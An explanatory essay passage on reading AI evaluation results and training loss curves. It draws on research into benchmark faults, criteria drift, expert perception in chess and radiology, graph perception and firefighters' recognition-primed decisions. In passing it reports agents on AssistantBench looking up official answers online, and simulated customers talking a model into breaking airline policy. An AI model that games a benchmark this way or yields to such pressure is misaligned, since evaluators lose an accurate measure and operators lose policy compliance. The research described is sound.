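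The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question on it. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

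### What transcripts reveal

Adding questions to an evaluation makes its score more precise, but someone still has to look at what the model did to tell whether the score measures the right thing.

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviors, and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. In roughly 40 percent of the failed tasks, the agent had met at least one environmental obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the official answer online in eight cases.

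The inspection also led the researchers to drop the results of one agent for TAU-bench, a customer service test. The agent came from the benchmark's official repository, and its instructions contained worked examples, some of which were actual test items. The researchers discovered this only after they had paid for the runs.

Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite problem in the airline part of the same test, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow a written policy. They had results for 13 models on 50 tasks and scored each agent by the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Language models then read the failed attempts, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

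They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The average agent reliably solved about ten tasks either way, so it had failed nearly all the tasks that were removed. The search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was likely to raise the scores. But a team at Amazon had audited the same benchmark and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so the faults are unlikely to be just one group's opinion.

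The transcripts also showed differences that would matter to a company choosing between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the strict measure, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

### Criteria that change during grading

Many evaluations have no answer key, so someone has to decide what counts as a good summary or a helpful reply. Reading the outputs can change that decision. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for a language model's work on 100 tweets, from which it had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities.

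The practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Another, unsure whether to accept "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. The first grades in a batch may therefore follow a different standard from the last, so a careful reader regrades the early outputs.

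Later work has questioned whether the new criteria are always better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. Some of their concerns faded once they saw the outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. The graders may have been learning what they wanted, or just reacting to a few examples. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports no major change to the criteria after experts used a chatbot directly, but these experts had already reviewed its outputs while the criteria were being developed. *RubricCraft* (2026) takes up the idea of criteria drift and looks for criteria where solutions differ.

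Writing more detailed criteria doesn't necessarily bring a language model's grades closer to those of human graders. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding short, concrete examples improved agreement between human and AI graders by 3 to 4 percent, while having a language model expand the criteria reduced it by 15 to 20 percent. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria without human grades made AI graders agree more with one another but not with people. An AI grader's verdict may also depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged, which should have flipped the verdict every time. It flipped in only 16.8 percent of cases with one model and 32.2 percent with another, though a small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may be due to faulty reversals.

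### Recognition and calculation

No study seems to have measured how much of this skill is perceptual. But some faults look distinctive, such as a score at chance level, a column of zeros, a transcript that stops after two steps, or the same error message repeated across attempts. People who have seen many of these could plausibly learn to spot them quickly, as they do a loss spike.

A table of scores doesn't show sampling error. When model B leads model A by 5 points, the table looks the same whether the two models disagreed on 14 questions or on 60. Experience can teach a reader to distrust small gaps, but the reader needs the results for each question, and a calculation, to tell whether this gap is more than sampling error.

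Readers need to recognize faults in transcripts and know the test. The AI systems that Mohl and colleagues used to search for faults flagged missing software packages in CORE-Bench, although installing the packages is part of the task. A person who didn't know the benchmark could easily make the same mistake.

Readers can also conclude too much from a few transcripts. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with little experience writing instructions for language models abandoned potentially good ones after a single failure. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and trust a test after a few clean transcripts. Suppose a flaw affects 5 percent of transcripts and a careful reader notices it 80 percent of the time. Each transcript then has a 4 percent chance of exposing the flaw, so the chance of finding nothing in k transcripts is 0.96ᵏ. After ten transcripts, the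 reader would still have about a two-in-three chance of missing the flaw. Reading about 75, the number Mohl and colleagues recommend, would bring that chance below 5 percent.

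## Perceptual skill, and how it differs from knowledge and calculation

*Perceptual skill* is the ability, gained through experience, to pick up information from a display without stopping to recall a fact or do a calculation. Suppose the loss in a training run starts to rise while the learning rate is falling. A reader with perceptual skill sees that the end of the curve looks wrong, perhaps before she can explain why. A reader who remembers that this shouldn't happen is using knowledge, one who fits a line to the last thousand steps and finds a positive slope is calculating, and one who calls the run fine because most runs are fine is guessing.

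These abilities work together. A researcher may see that something is off, remember what usually causes it, and calculate whether it matters. People can learn a rule from a manual and have a program do a calculation, but perceptual skill seems to require looking at many cases.

Guessing can look like skill. If nine in ten loss spikes recover on their own, someone who always predicts recovery will be right 90 percent of the time without looking at a single plot. Psychologists therefore measure the *hit rate*, the share of faulty cases that a person flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of healthy cases that the person flags by mistake. They combine the two as

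d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Anyone who flags faulty and healthy cases equally often scores zero. A reader who flags 69 percent of faulty runs and 31 percent of healthy ones scores about 1.

### Chunks and templates

The best-known research on expert perception comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters found the strong moves sooner than good amateurs did, though they didn't look much further ahead. De Groot then showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The strongest players placed nearly every piece correctly, while an ordinary club player managed about half.

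A good general memory could explain that result, so Chase and Simon (1973) added a control. They let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each look at a board for five seconds. When the board held about 25 pieces in a position from a real game, the master recalled about 16, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When they scattered the pieces at random, all three players recalled only a few, and the master had no advantage. His memory was good only for arrangements that resembled ones he had seen before.

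Chase and Simon also timed the players as they put the pieces back. Players placed a few pieces in quick succession, paused for more than two seconds, and then placed a few more. Pieces placed in the same burst tended to be related, for example because one defended another. Chase and Simon concluded that players store familiar groups of pieces as *chunks* and recognize each chunk as one unit. A master and a beginner can hold a similar number of chunks in mind, but the master's chunks contain more pieces.

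Chunks alone could not easily explain how masters remember several boards shown one after another, because that would take more chunks than people can hold in mind at once. In the 1990s Gobet and Simon proposed that the most familiar chunks grow into *templates*. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns and pieces that nearly always appear in a certain opening, and slots for the details that vary. The player recognizes the core and only has to fill in the slots. Gobet and Simon also pooled many recall experiments and found that masters do have a small advantage with random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

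An experienced researcher may have something like a template for a language model's loss curve. Its core would be the steep fall, the long slow decline and the final dip, with slots for the starting loss, the warmup length and the step when the learning rate starts to fall. This would explain why a departure from the usual shape stands out, but nobody seems to have tested this idea. Also, the chess experiments measured memory for positions, and a researcher doesn't need to redraw a curve from memory to judge it well.

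### Learning which features matter

Other researchers have studied how people learn to notice differences they used to miss. In 1955 James and Eleanor Gibson showed people a loosely coiled scribble, then asked them to pick out exact copies from a pack of cards. Many of the other scribbles differed from the target only in the number of turns, how stretched the coil was, or which way it faced, and at first people accepted many of these as copies. Without being told which answers were correct, adults needed about three passes through the pack to get every card right, and young children needed about twice as many.

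The Gibsons argued that the information had always been in the drawings and that the participants had learned to pick up more of it. Eleanor Gibson developed this into a theory of *perceptual learning*, in which people improve by finding the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Philip Kellman later distinguished two kinds of improvement. In *discovery*, a learner finds the informative features and stops attending to the rest. In *fluency*, the learner picks up those features faster and with less effort.

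For loss curves, discovery would include learning that the jitter between neighbouring steps is mostly noise and that the level the loss returns to after a spike is very informative. A fluent reader would see that level without searching for it.

The two theories make different predictions about unfamiliar runs. If researchers rely mainly on stored chunks, a new model design whose healthy curve has an unusual shape should confuse them. If they have learned features that hold across designs, such as whether the loss returns to its earlier path, they should read the curve more accurately. Researchers probably use both processes, as people seem to in other visual skills.

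### What radiologists get from a glance

Radiology is a closer comparison than chess, because a radiologist looks at a noisy picture and decides whether something is wrong. In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, for 200 milliseconds each, which is too short to move the eyes around the picture. The radiologists still detected 70 percent of the abnormal films, compared with 97 percent with unlimited time. A hit rate alone can mislead, because someone who calls every film abnormal will catch all the abnormal ones.

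Later experiments by Evans and colleagues dealt with that problem and added untrained participants. In 2013 they showed mammograms to radiologists and cell samples to the specialists who examine them, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The experts scored a d′ of about 1, and the untrained groups did no better than chance. The experts also did no better than chance when asked to point to the abnormality on a blank outline. They had registered that the picture was abnormal without finding where. In a 2016 study, radiologists did better than chance even when they glimpsed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other.

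The usual explanation is that an expert first forms an impression of the whole image, which then guides a detailed search. In *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents*, van Montfort, Kok and colleagues (2020) discuss this *holistic model* alongside the *information-reduction hypothesis*, which holds that experts learn to skip whatever is irrelevant to the task. The two are compatible and roughly match what Kellman calls fluency and discovery.

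Eye-tracking studies fit both ideas. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019), Waite, Grigorian and colleagues review findings that experts look at an abnormality sooner than novices, with fewer stops along the way. Novices spend more time on conspicuous but unimportant things, such as the heart when the task is to find a lung nodule. But an expert who skips most of the image can miss something unexpected.

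Most of these studies compare experts with novices at one moment, so they can't show how any individual changes. van Montfort and colleagues followed Dutch radiology residents through up to nine tests each over five years of training. They used 48 questions about CT scans, which residents view by scrolling through a stack of images, and recorded which image was on the screen at each moment. As training went on, residents spent a smaller share of their time on sweeps through more than half the stack and a larger share on the images that mattered for the question. Both changes were in the direction the theories predict.

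Neither measure predicted whether a resident got the diagnosis right, so on this test a resident could look like an expert without being accurate. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who glances at a dashboard and moves on may be skilled, or may have stopped paying attention.

Radiology also shows that knowing what to look for isn't enough. Teachers often tell students to inspect an X-ray in a fixed order so they don't skip anything. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, students trained this way covered more of the image but interpreted it no better than untrained students. Another study had similar results. However, physician assistants who learned specific eye movements got better at finding nodules.

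A radiologist can miss an abnormality by never looking at it, by looking too briefly to recognize it, or by looking long enough and dismissing it. Researchers can miss a fault in a training run in the same ways. They might never open the plot of the gradient norm, pass over a small shift in it, or notice the shift and decide it's harmless. Better perception would help mainly with the first two. A researcher who dismisses a visible shift may need to know more about what can cause it.

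### How people see trends in graphs

A loss curve is much simpler than a chest X-ray. Lorenzo Ciccione, Stanislas Dehaene and others have tested what people can see in briefly shown graphs. *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (2021) reports that adults who saw a noisy cloud of points for a tenth of a second could accurately judge whether it was rising or falling.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, repeated the test online with 3,943 adults. Each person saw 112 scatterplots with different slopes, amounts of noise and numbers of points, and pressed a key for "up" or "down". Their answers closely followed the t-value that a statistician would compute to test for a trend:

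t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the horizontal and vertical positions and n is the number of points. With a correlation of 0.5, t is 2.3 for 18 points and 4.6 for 66. People were accordingly more accurate when there were more points, even though they had no time to count them. Extra points didn't slow them down, which suggests that they took in the cloud as a whole.

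The researchers gave the same test to 87 Himba people in Namibia, who had little or no schooling and no exposure to graphs, and to 27 French six-year-olds who had not yet studied graphs. Both groups' answers also followed the t-value, but less precisely. Precision here is the steepness of the curve relating a person's answers to t, so a higher number means the person can detect a weaker trend. Median precision was 1.26 for the online adults, 0.32 for the Himba and 0.12 for the children. Unfamiliarity with tablets may account for some of the gap.

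Among the online adults with degrees, those who had studied engineering, statistics or science had an average precision of 1.51, compared with 1.27 for the others. Precision also rose with self-reported knowledge of statistics, but the correlation was only 0.21, so such knowledge accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Training may make people better at seeing trends, or people who are already good at it may be drawn to technical subjects. People seem to need no training to judge a trend's direction, though they can get better at it.

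Seeing a trend is easier than judging whether it is statistically significant. *A randomized trial in a massive online open course* found that people don't know what a statistically significant relationship looks like on a scatterplot, but they can learn. So a researcher may correctly see that the loss has drifted upward but misjudge whether the drift is larger than the usual noise.

### Why spikes can distort a trend

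Loss curves contain spikes, so it matters whether a reader can ignore them. In *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022) briefly showed participants plots of 18 points, up to four of which followed a different line from the rest. Participants then rotated a line until it matched the trend. Those who knew nothing about outliers chose almost exactly the line that a calculation using every point would give.

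Another group was told to ignore outliers, and their lines were still biased, though less so. A third group had to say whether there were any outliers before drawing the line. They were fairly good at spotting outliers, but their lines were still biased unless the outliers were far from the other points. Everyone had at least a master's degree, so the bias isn't just a beginner's mistake, though each group had only ten people.

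A loss spike may therefore still bias a reader's impression of the trend even after she has noticed it. But a spike is usually several high values in a row, and clusters may affect trend estimates differently from isolated points. *Comparing the effect of single outliers and outlier clusters on trend estimation* notes that an earlier experiment found no effect from a separate cluster of outliers. The safest course is to hide the spike and compare the curve on either side of it.

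The participants also drew lines steeper than the standard statistical fit, even when there were no outliers. The standard fit minimizes the vertical distances between the points and the line. People's lines came closer to minimizing the perpendicular distances, as if they were judging the tilt of a long, thin object. If this carries over to loss curves, a reader will tend to overestimate how fast a noisy loss is falling, so it is safer to calculate the rate when it matters.

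### From the shape to its meaning

The evidence partly supports the view these experiments suggest, that anyone can see that a curve has bent and experience is needed only to know what the bend means in that kind of run.

The flashed plots contained only straight-line trends. A bend is harder to detect because a reader has to compare the slopes before and after it, and each half of the plot has fewer points and covers a shorter distance. If the points are evenly spaced and equally noisy, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is four times that of a single slope fitted to the whole plot, so a change of slope must be four times as large as an overall slope to stand out equally well. If people's perception of bends also follows the statistics, a beginner should see an obvious bend but miss many slight ones.

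Interpreting a shape in a graph depends heavily on what the reader knows. In *Professionals Read Graphs*, Roth and Bowen used two case studies to argue that graph reading isn't a general skill that transfers between subjects. How well scientists interpreted a graph depended on how familiar they were with the phenomenon behind it. *Emergence of Graphing Practices in Scientific Research* (2004) cites studies in which scientists were far from perfect at interpreting graphs from undergraduate courses in their own disciplines. Their interpretations were judged against what a course instructor would have accepted, so some of the errors may reflect unfamiliarity with textbook conventions.

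A physicist who has never trained a model could probably see that a loss curve starts flat, but wouldn't know to check whether warmup is the cause.

Experience also affects which details people notice, so the division is too neat. *Emergence of Graphing Practices in Scientific Research* draws on five years of fieldwork, during which scientists also thought aloud while reading familiar and unfamiliar graphs. It concludes that scientists develop the ability to perceive the relevant detail in a graph during research, together with the ability to explain where that detail comes from. *From Thing to Sign and "Natural Object"*, by Roth, Bowen and Masciotra, describes how readers started with marks on paper that had no definite meaning yet, and how the elements they could perceive changed as they worked on the graph.

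A brain-imaging study, *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, proposes that people first process a graph's orientation, as they would any object's, and then its mathematical meaning. But even the simple task of judging whether a graph goes up or down activated brain areas involved in mathematics and higher spatial reasoning, so that judgment may not be purely perceptual.

Almost anyone can probably see a large change in the direction of a training curve. Experience likely helps people notice small changes, decide which part of the plot to examine, and, above all, know whether a change is normal at that point in the run.

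### How the display changes what a reader can see

A fault in a training log can be obvious or hard to see depending on how the researcher plots it, and the range of the vertical axis alone can make the difference. A rise in loss from 2.85 to 2.90 takes up less than half a percent of the plot's height on an axis from 0 to 11, but a quarter of it on an axis from 2.8 to 3.0.

Many researchers plot loss curves on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On a linear horizontal axis of 100,000 steps, the first 1,000 steps occupy 1 percent of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000, they occupy 60 percent, and the second half of the run shrinks to 6 percent. This makes the start of a run easy to examine but a fault near the end hard to spot.

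Logarithmic axes can also straighten a curve. Over long stretches, the loss L often falls roughly as a power of the amount of data x:

L = a·x⁻ᵇ, so ln L = ln a − b ln x

The second form is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a reader can look for departures from it. Even a healthy curve gradually flattens away from that line, though, because text is never fully predictable and training usually can't remove all of the loss.

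Experiments on extrapolation suggest why a straight line helps. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue the trends in scatterplots. The participants continued straight lines precisely. People often underestimate exponential growth, and a logarithmic axis can reduce that error. But someone who can continue the line may not understand what it means. LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) reports that the public understood such graphs poorly and that the choice of scale affected people's views on policy. Researchers use these axes far more often than the public does, so they probably misread them less.

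**Smoothing.** Most dashboards can replace each value with a running average. A common version is

sₜ = β·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·Lₜ

where Lₜ is the loss at step t, sₜ is the smoothed value, and β sets how much of the past to keep. With β = 0.99 and independent noise from step to step, smoothing shrinks the noise to about a fourteenth of its size. Suppose the loss jitters by about 0.1 and its level rises by 0.05. The rise is hard to see in the raw curve, but after smoothing the jitter is only about 0.007 and the rise is plain.

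The same setting turns a one-step spike of height 5 into a bump of height 0.05, which looks just like a small drift. A lasting change also shows up late, taking 69 steps to reach half its full height on the plot. A reader should therefore look at both the raw and the smoothed curves.

The loss can keep falling despite some faults, like the one in SmolLM3's initial weights, so the reader needs a healthy run for comparison. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reported a way to get this reference from smaller models. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincided, which the paper calls *collapse*.

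Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended this to families of language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. They divide the loss at each point by the final loss and plot it against the fraction of training completed:

ℓ(t/T) = L(t) / L(T)

where T is the total number of steps. The curves coincide only if the models share a learning-rate schedule, train on the same number of tokens per weight, and have the same value of

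τ = B / (ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, D the total number of training tokens, and λ the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Roughly, τ is the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its past updates.

The final loss, L(T), is unknown during a run, so the researchers choose the value that best aligns the new curve with a small finished model's curve over the stretch from 25 to 50 percent of training. They then watch the gap between the two curves.

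They found a real fault this way in a model with 1.8 billion weights. On the ordinary plot, even after smoothing, the loss began to rise only after 90 percent of the run. Comparison with the curve of a model with 500 million weights showed that the run had started to go wrong at about 60 percent. The model was training on 234 tokens per weight, or about 420 billion in total, so the fault was present for roughly 126 billion tokens before it appeared on the ordinary plot.

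The earlier date also changed the diagnosis. The team saw that the trouble had begun when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. If the rise had seemed to start near the end, they might have looked for repetitive data in the last part of the run. They tried several batch sizes, compared each with the reference, and traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. The error appeared only when the machines processed the data in portions of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from before the 60 percent mark, and the new curve stayed close to the reference.

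Subtracting the expected loss curve from the actual one makes the perceptual task easier. Suppose the loss should fall from 2.50 to 2.40 over some stretch but falls only to 2.42. On the ordinary plot, the reader sees a falling curve and has to judge whether it is falling fast enough. On a plot of the difference, the same stretch rises from 0 to 0.02, and the reader only has to see that the line is going up.

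Perceptual skill doesn't replace knowledge, because a gap can also open in a healthy run. In the same model family, the larger models drifted from the reference late in training at 234 tokens per weight. Bergsma and colleagues found that training loss was improving more than expected, while held-out loss was improving as expected. A reader who assumed that every gap was a software fault would have searched for a bug unnecessarily.

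### Three tests for curve reading

Whether reading training curves is a perceptual skill in the sense that reading X-rays is one can be settled by experiment.

To test speed, researchers of different experience would see real loss curves for half a second and call each run healthy or faulty. If the experienced ones had a higher d′, they must have learned something that needs no deliberate calculation. The faults would have to be subtle, because anyone can see a curve shoot upward. The experiment should also include a control like Chase and Simon's random boards. One option is to show the loss from one run above the gradient norm from another, so that each plot looks normal but the two don't belong together. Experts who rely on familiar combinations should lose much of their advantage on these pairs.

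**Difficulty of putting it into words.** Experienced readers would write down everything they look for, and beginners would apply the list to new curves. If the beginners then did as well as the experts, the skill would consist mostly of rules. If they did much worse, the experts would be using something they had not written down. This test is weaker than the others because people also forget to mention rules they know well.

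Perceptual skill should transfer to new cases of the same kind, such as runs with new data, random seeds and model sizes. An expert who has only memorized past runs should do badly on these. But perceptual skill shouldn't extend much further. A study cited by Waite and colleagues found that radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in the children's picture books. Similarly, researchers who are good at reading language-model loss curves might have little advantage with the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning until they had seen many of those too.

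Nobody seems to have run these tests on machine-learning researchers. The direct evidence is mainly teams' accounts of their own work. In one, the SmolLM3 engineer saw a noisy curve and remembered an old bug. That sounds like recognition, but such accounts leave out how long the person looked and how often similar feelings were wrong. The outside readers of Marin's loss curve could all see the spikes but disagreed about what they meant.

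## Recognition-primed decision making: from seeing a pattern to acting on it

A researcher who notices a loss spike still has to decide whether to let the run continue, stop it or investigate. The best-known account of how experienced people make such decisions quickly comes from studies of firefighters. In a *recognition-primed decision*, a person recognizes a situation as typical and checks the first action that comes to mind, without comparing it with others.

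### Interviews with fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers who had commanded crews at fires and rescues. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and none had fewer than 12. The researchers asked them to describe incidents that had tested their skill.

Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went back over every *decision point*, a moment when the officer could have acted differently. They asked what the officer had seen and known at that moment, what other actions had come to mind, how long the decision took, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

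The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of them, or 81 percent, the officer recognized the situation as typical and went straight to a response. Officers compared options at only 18 points, or just under 12 percent, although the researchers had expected officers in a hurry to narrow the choice to two options and compare those. At the other 11, the officer had to invent a response. About 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute, and the officers rarely thought of themselves as having decided anything.

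The researchers had also expected officers to think of particular past fires, but found only three such cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers seemed to have merged their many fires into general types.

In one fire, an oil tank ruptured at a pumping station in midwinter, and the local crews had never seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," their commander recalled. They struggled for days, then called in consultants who saw immediately what to do. The officers relied on recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points in this fire, compared with 117 of the 134 in all the others.

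### What recognition provides

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, list four things a person gets from recognizing a situation: the *cues* that matter (visible features that indicate what is happening), realistic goals, *expectancies* about what should happen next, and a typical action.

For example, a commander looked through a basement window and saw fire in a laundry chute. There was no smoke at the front of the building, so he took it for a fire that had just started in a vertical shaft. He knew he had to find out how far it had climbed, and his goal was to put it out. He expected his crews to be able to get above it, so he sent them to the first and second floors with hoses. They reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and then he saw smoke coming from under the roof. This changed his view of the situation and his goal, so he called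 for a second unit and told his crews to stop fighting the fire and search for residents.

Expectancies are especially useful for detecting a misread situation. Someone who misreads a situation will probably choose a goal and an action that suit the misreading, so everything still seems to fit. But the misreading also leads them to predict what will happen next, and they can notice the mistake if something else happens.

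In another case, a captain led his crew into a house and sprayed water on the flames. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit together as they would in a normal fire.

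An expectancy is more useful if it has a deadline. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his crew's water was reaching the base of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning farther inside. Without that deadline, his crew could have kept spraying the wrong place for much longer.

Expectancies can also mislead. A researcher who expects the loss to recover from a spike may see every small dip as the start of the recovery. In 1993, Klein asked, among other open research questions, when expectancies help experienced people notice a mistake and when they blind people to it.

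### A loss spike in the night

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes three variants of the model. In a *simple match*, the person recognizes the situation and carries out the usual response. In *diagnosis*, the situation is unclear or an expectation has failed, so the person looks for a story that explains the evidence. In *mental simulation*, the person understands the situation but isn't sure the action will work, so they imagine carrying it out and fix any problems that come up.

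In this invented example, a language model is training on 64 GPUs, each with its own copy of the weights. Each step takes four seconds, and the program saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. At 2:40 in the morning, an alarm wakes the researcher on call. The loss has jumped from 2.31 to 2.60 at step 82,140. Her screen also shows the gradient norm, the position in the training data and a list of hardware alerts.

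The gradient norm, normally about 0.2, reached 1.8 and is already falling. The run has had ten spikes like this, and nine recovered without help. The researcher recognizes another short spike, which is a simple match. The cues that matter are the loss and the gradient norm. Her goal is to avoid interrupting a healthy run, and the usual action is to leave it alone. She expects the loss to return to about 2.31 within 200 steps, or 13 minutes, and will go back to bed if it does.

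Suppose instead that the loss has settled at 2.42 by step 82,340. This should worry her more than the spike itself did. Say that 90 percent of such spikes are harmless, that 95 percent of the harmless ones recover within 200 steps, and that only 20 percent of the serious ones seem to. The probability that this one is serious is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

It was 0.10 before the deadline passed, and it would have fallen to about 0.02 if the loss had recovered.

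To diagnose the problem, she considers two possible causes shown elsewhere on the screen. The program opened a new data file at step 81,600, and one GPU had a memory error at step 82,139. If the new file contained harder text, the loss should have risen when the program opened it, 540 steps before the spike, but it didn't. If the error corrupted that GPU's copy of the weights, that GPU's loss should be much higher than the others'. She plots the loss for each GPU. Sixty-three are close to 2.32 and one is at 8.7, which gives an average of 2.42. The memory error explains both the timing and the size of the rise.

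The usual response is to replace the GPU and restart from the latest checkpoint. When she imagines doing this, she realizes that the latest checkpoint is from step 82,500, because the run has reached step 82,520. By step 82,500, the faulty GPU had been contributing bad gradients for 360 steps. She decides to go back to step 82,000 instead, which means repeating 520 steps and will use about 37 GPU-hours. Imagining the restart again, she realizes that the scheduling software might give her the same GPU, so she excludes it first. She also forms a new expectancy, that the loss will pass step 82,140 without a spike. If it spikes there again, the GPU probably wasn't the whole cause.

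She compared two explanations, but she took the first remedy that came to mind and fixed its flaws. She never listed the possible remedies, such as lowering the learning rate or skipping some data, and chose the best from them.

Mental simulation reveals only the problems a person can imagine. One of the fire commanders had to secure a semiconscious woman who was hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. In less than a minute, he considered and rejected a rescue harness and then two ways of using a strap. He settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized afterwards that he could have used a simple rope.

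Diagnosis has a similar weakness. Klein and colleagues discuss an Israeli general who had to decide whether a Libyan airliner was on a legitimate flight after it seemed to prepare for landing and then fled west. He tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, and when he couldn't, he concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate. The crew was actually lost, and more than 100 people died when Israeli fighters brought the plane down. Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy even in hindsight. Still, the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none. A researcher who can't think of a harmless cause for a strange curve could make the same mistake.

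### The evidence for the model

The original evidence is what officers remembered. About a third of the incidents had happened less than three months before the interview, but the floor collapse had happened ten years before. In a critical chapter of the 1993 book, the psychologist Michael Doherty argued that people may construct explanations for their actions afterwards. A commander who remembers thinking of only one option may have weighed others unconsciously.

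Klein replied that people probably couldn't do such an analysis in under a minute, and that the commanders firmly denied doing it. The denials don't rebut Doherty's point that people can't observe the whole process. A better defence is that the interviewers were looking for comparisons. They asked about options first and turned to other descriptions only when officers reported none, so they probably didn't talk the officers into the result.

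The figure of 80 percent also depends on what counts as a decision. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and including more routine moments raises the share that officers handled by recognition. Later studies, which concentrated on harder decisions, found lower shares. Klein and colleagues give these figures:

| Group | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
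| Fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The researchers classed a decision as analytical if it showed any sign of a comparison, even an abandoned one, so the shares in the table may be somewhat low. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with Klein (2008), who puts the usual range at 80 to 90 percent. The original study also didn't formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way, though a later study found agreement of 87 to 94 percent.

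The gap between experienced and novice commanders in the second study is 12 points, with a standard error of about 11 points if the decisions are independent. So these figures don't establish that experts use recognition more often than novices.

The interviews also don't show that the experts decided well. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided, not whether they were right, and noticed errors of judgment in some incidents. They wrote that they weren't presenting their data as firm evidence for the model. In 1997 Klein explained that this kind of research treats experts' strategies as the standard because it concentrates on tasks with no right answer. Using experts as the standard makes their mistakes hard to detect, and Doherty complained that the approach had no definition of an error.

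Experienced people can repeat mistakes. The 1993 book describes simulated exercises in which naval officers faced a massive attack from one direction. Some held aircraft back in case of attacks from elsewhere, though nobody had reported any, and barely survived. They admitted this had been foolish, but some did it again in the next exercise.

In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, Collins accepts that such stories can convey subtle points of expertise but doubts that they can reliably establish cause and effect.

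*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, defends the model by arguing that intuition looks poor in many experiments because the participants are students doing unfamiliar tasks. That is a fair objection to applying those results to fire commanders, but it doesn't show that the commanders' intuitions are accurate. Their accuracy also depends on how reliable the cues are. The company also attributes most of the exceptions in the original study to the pumping-station fire, but only 12 of the 29 came from there.

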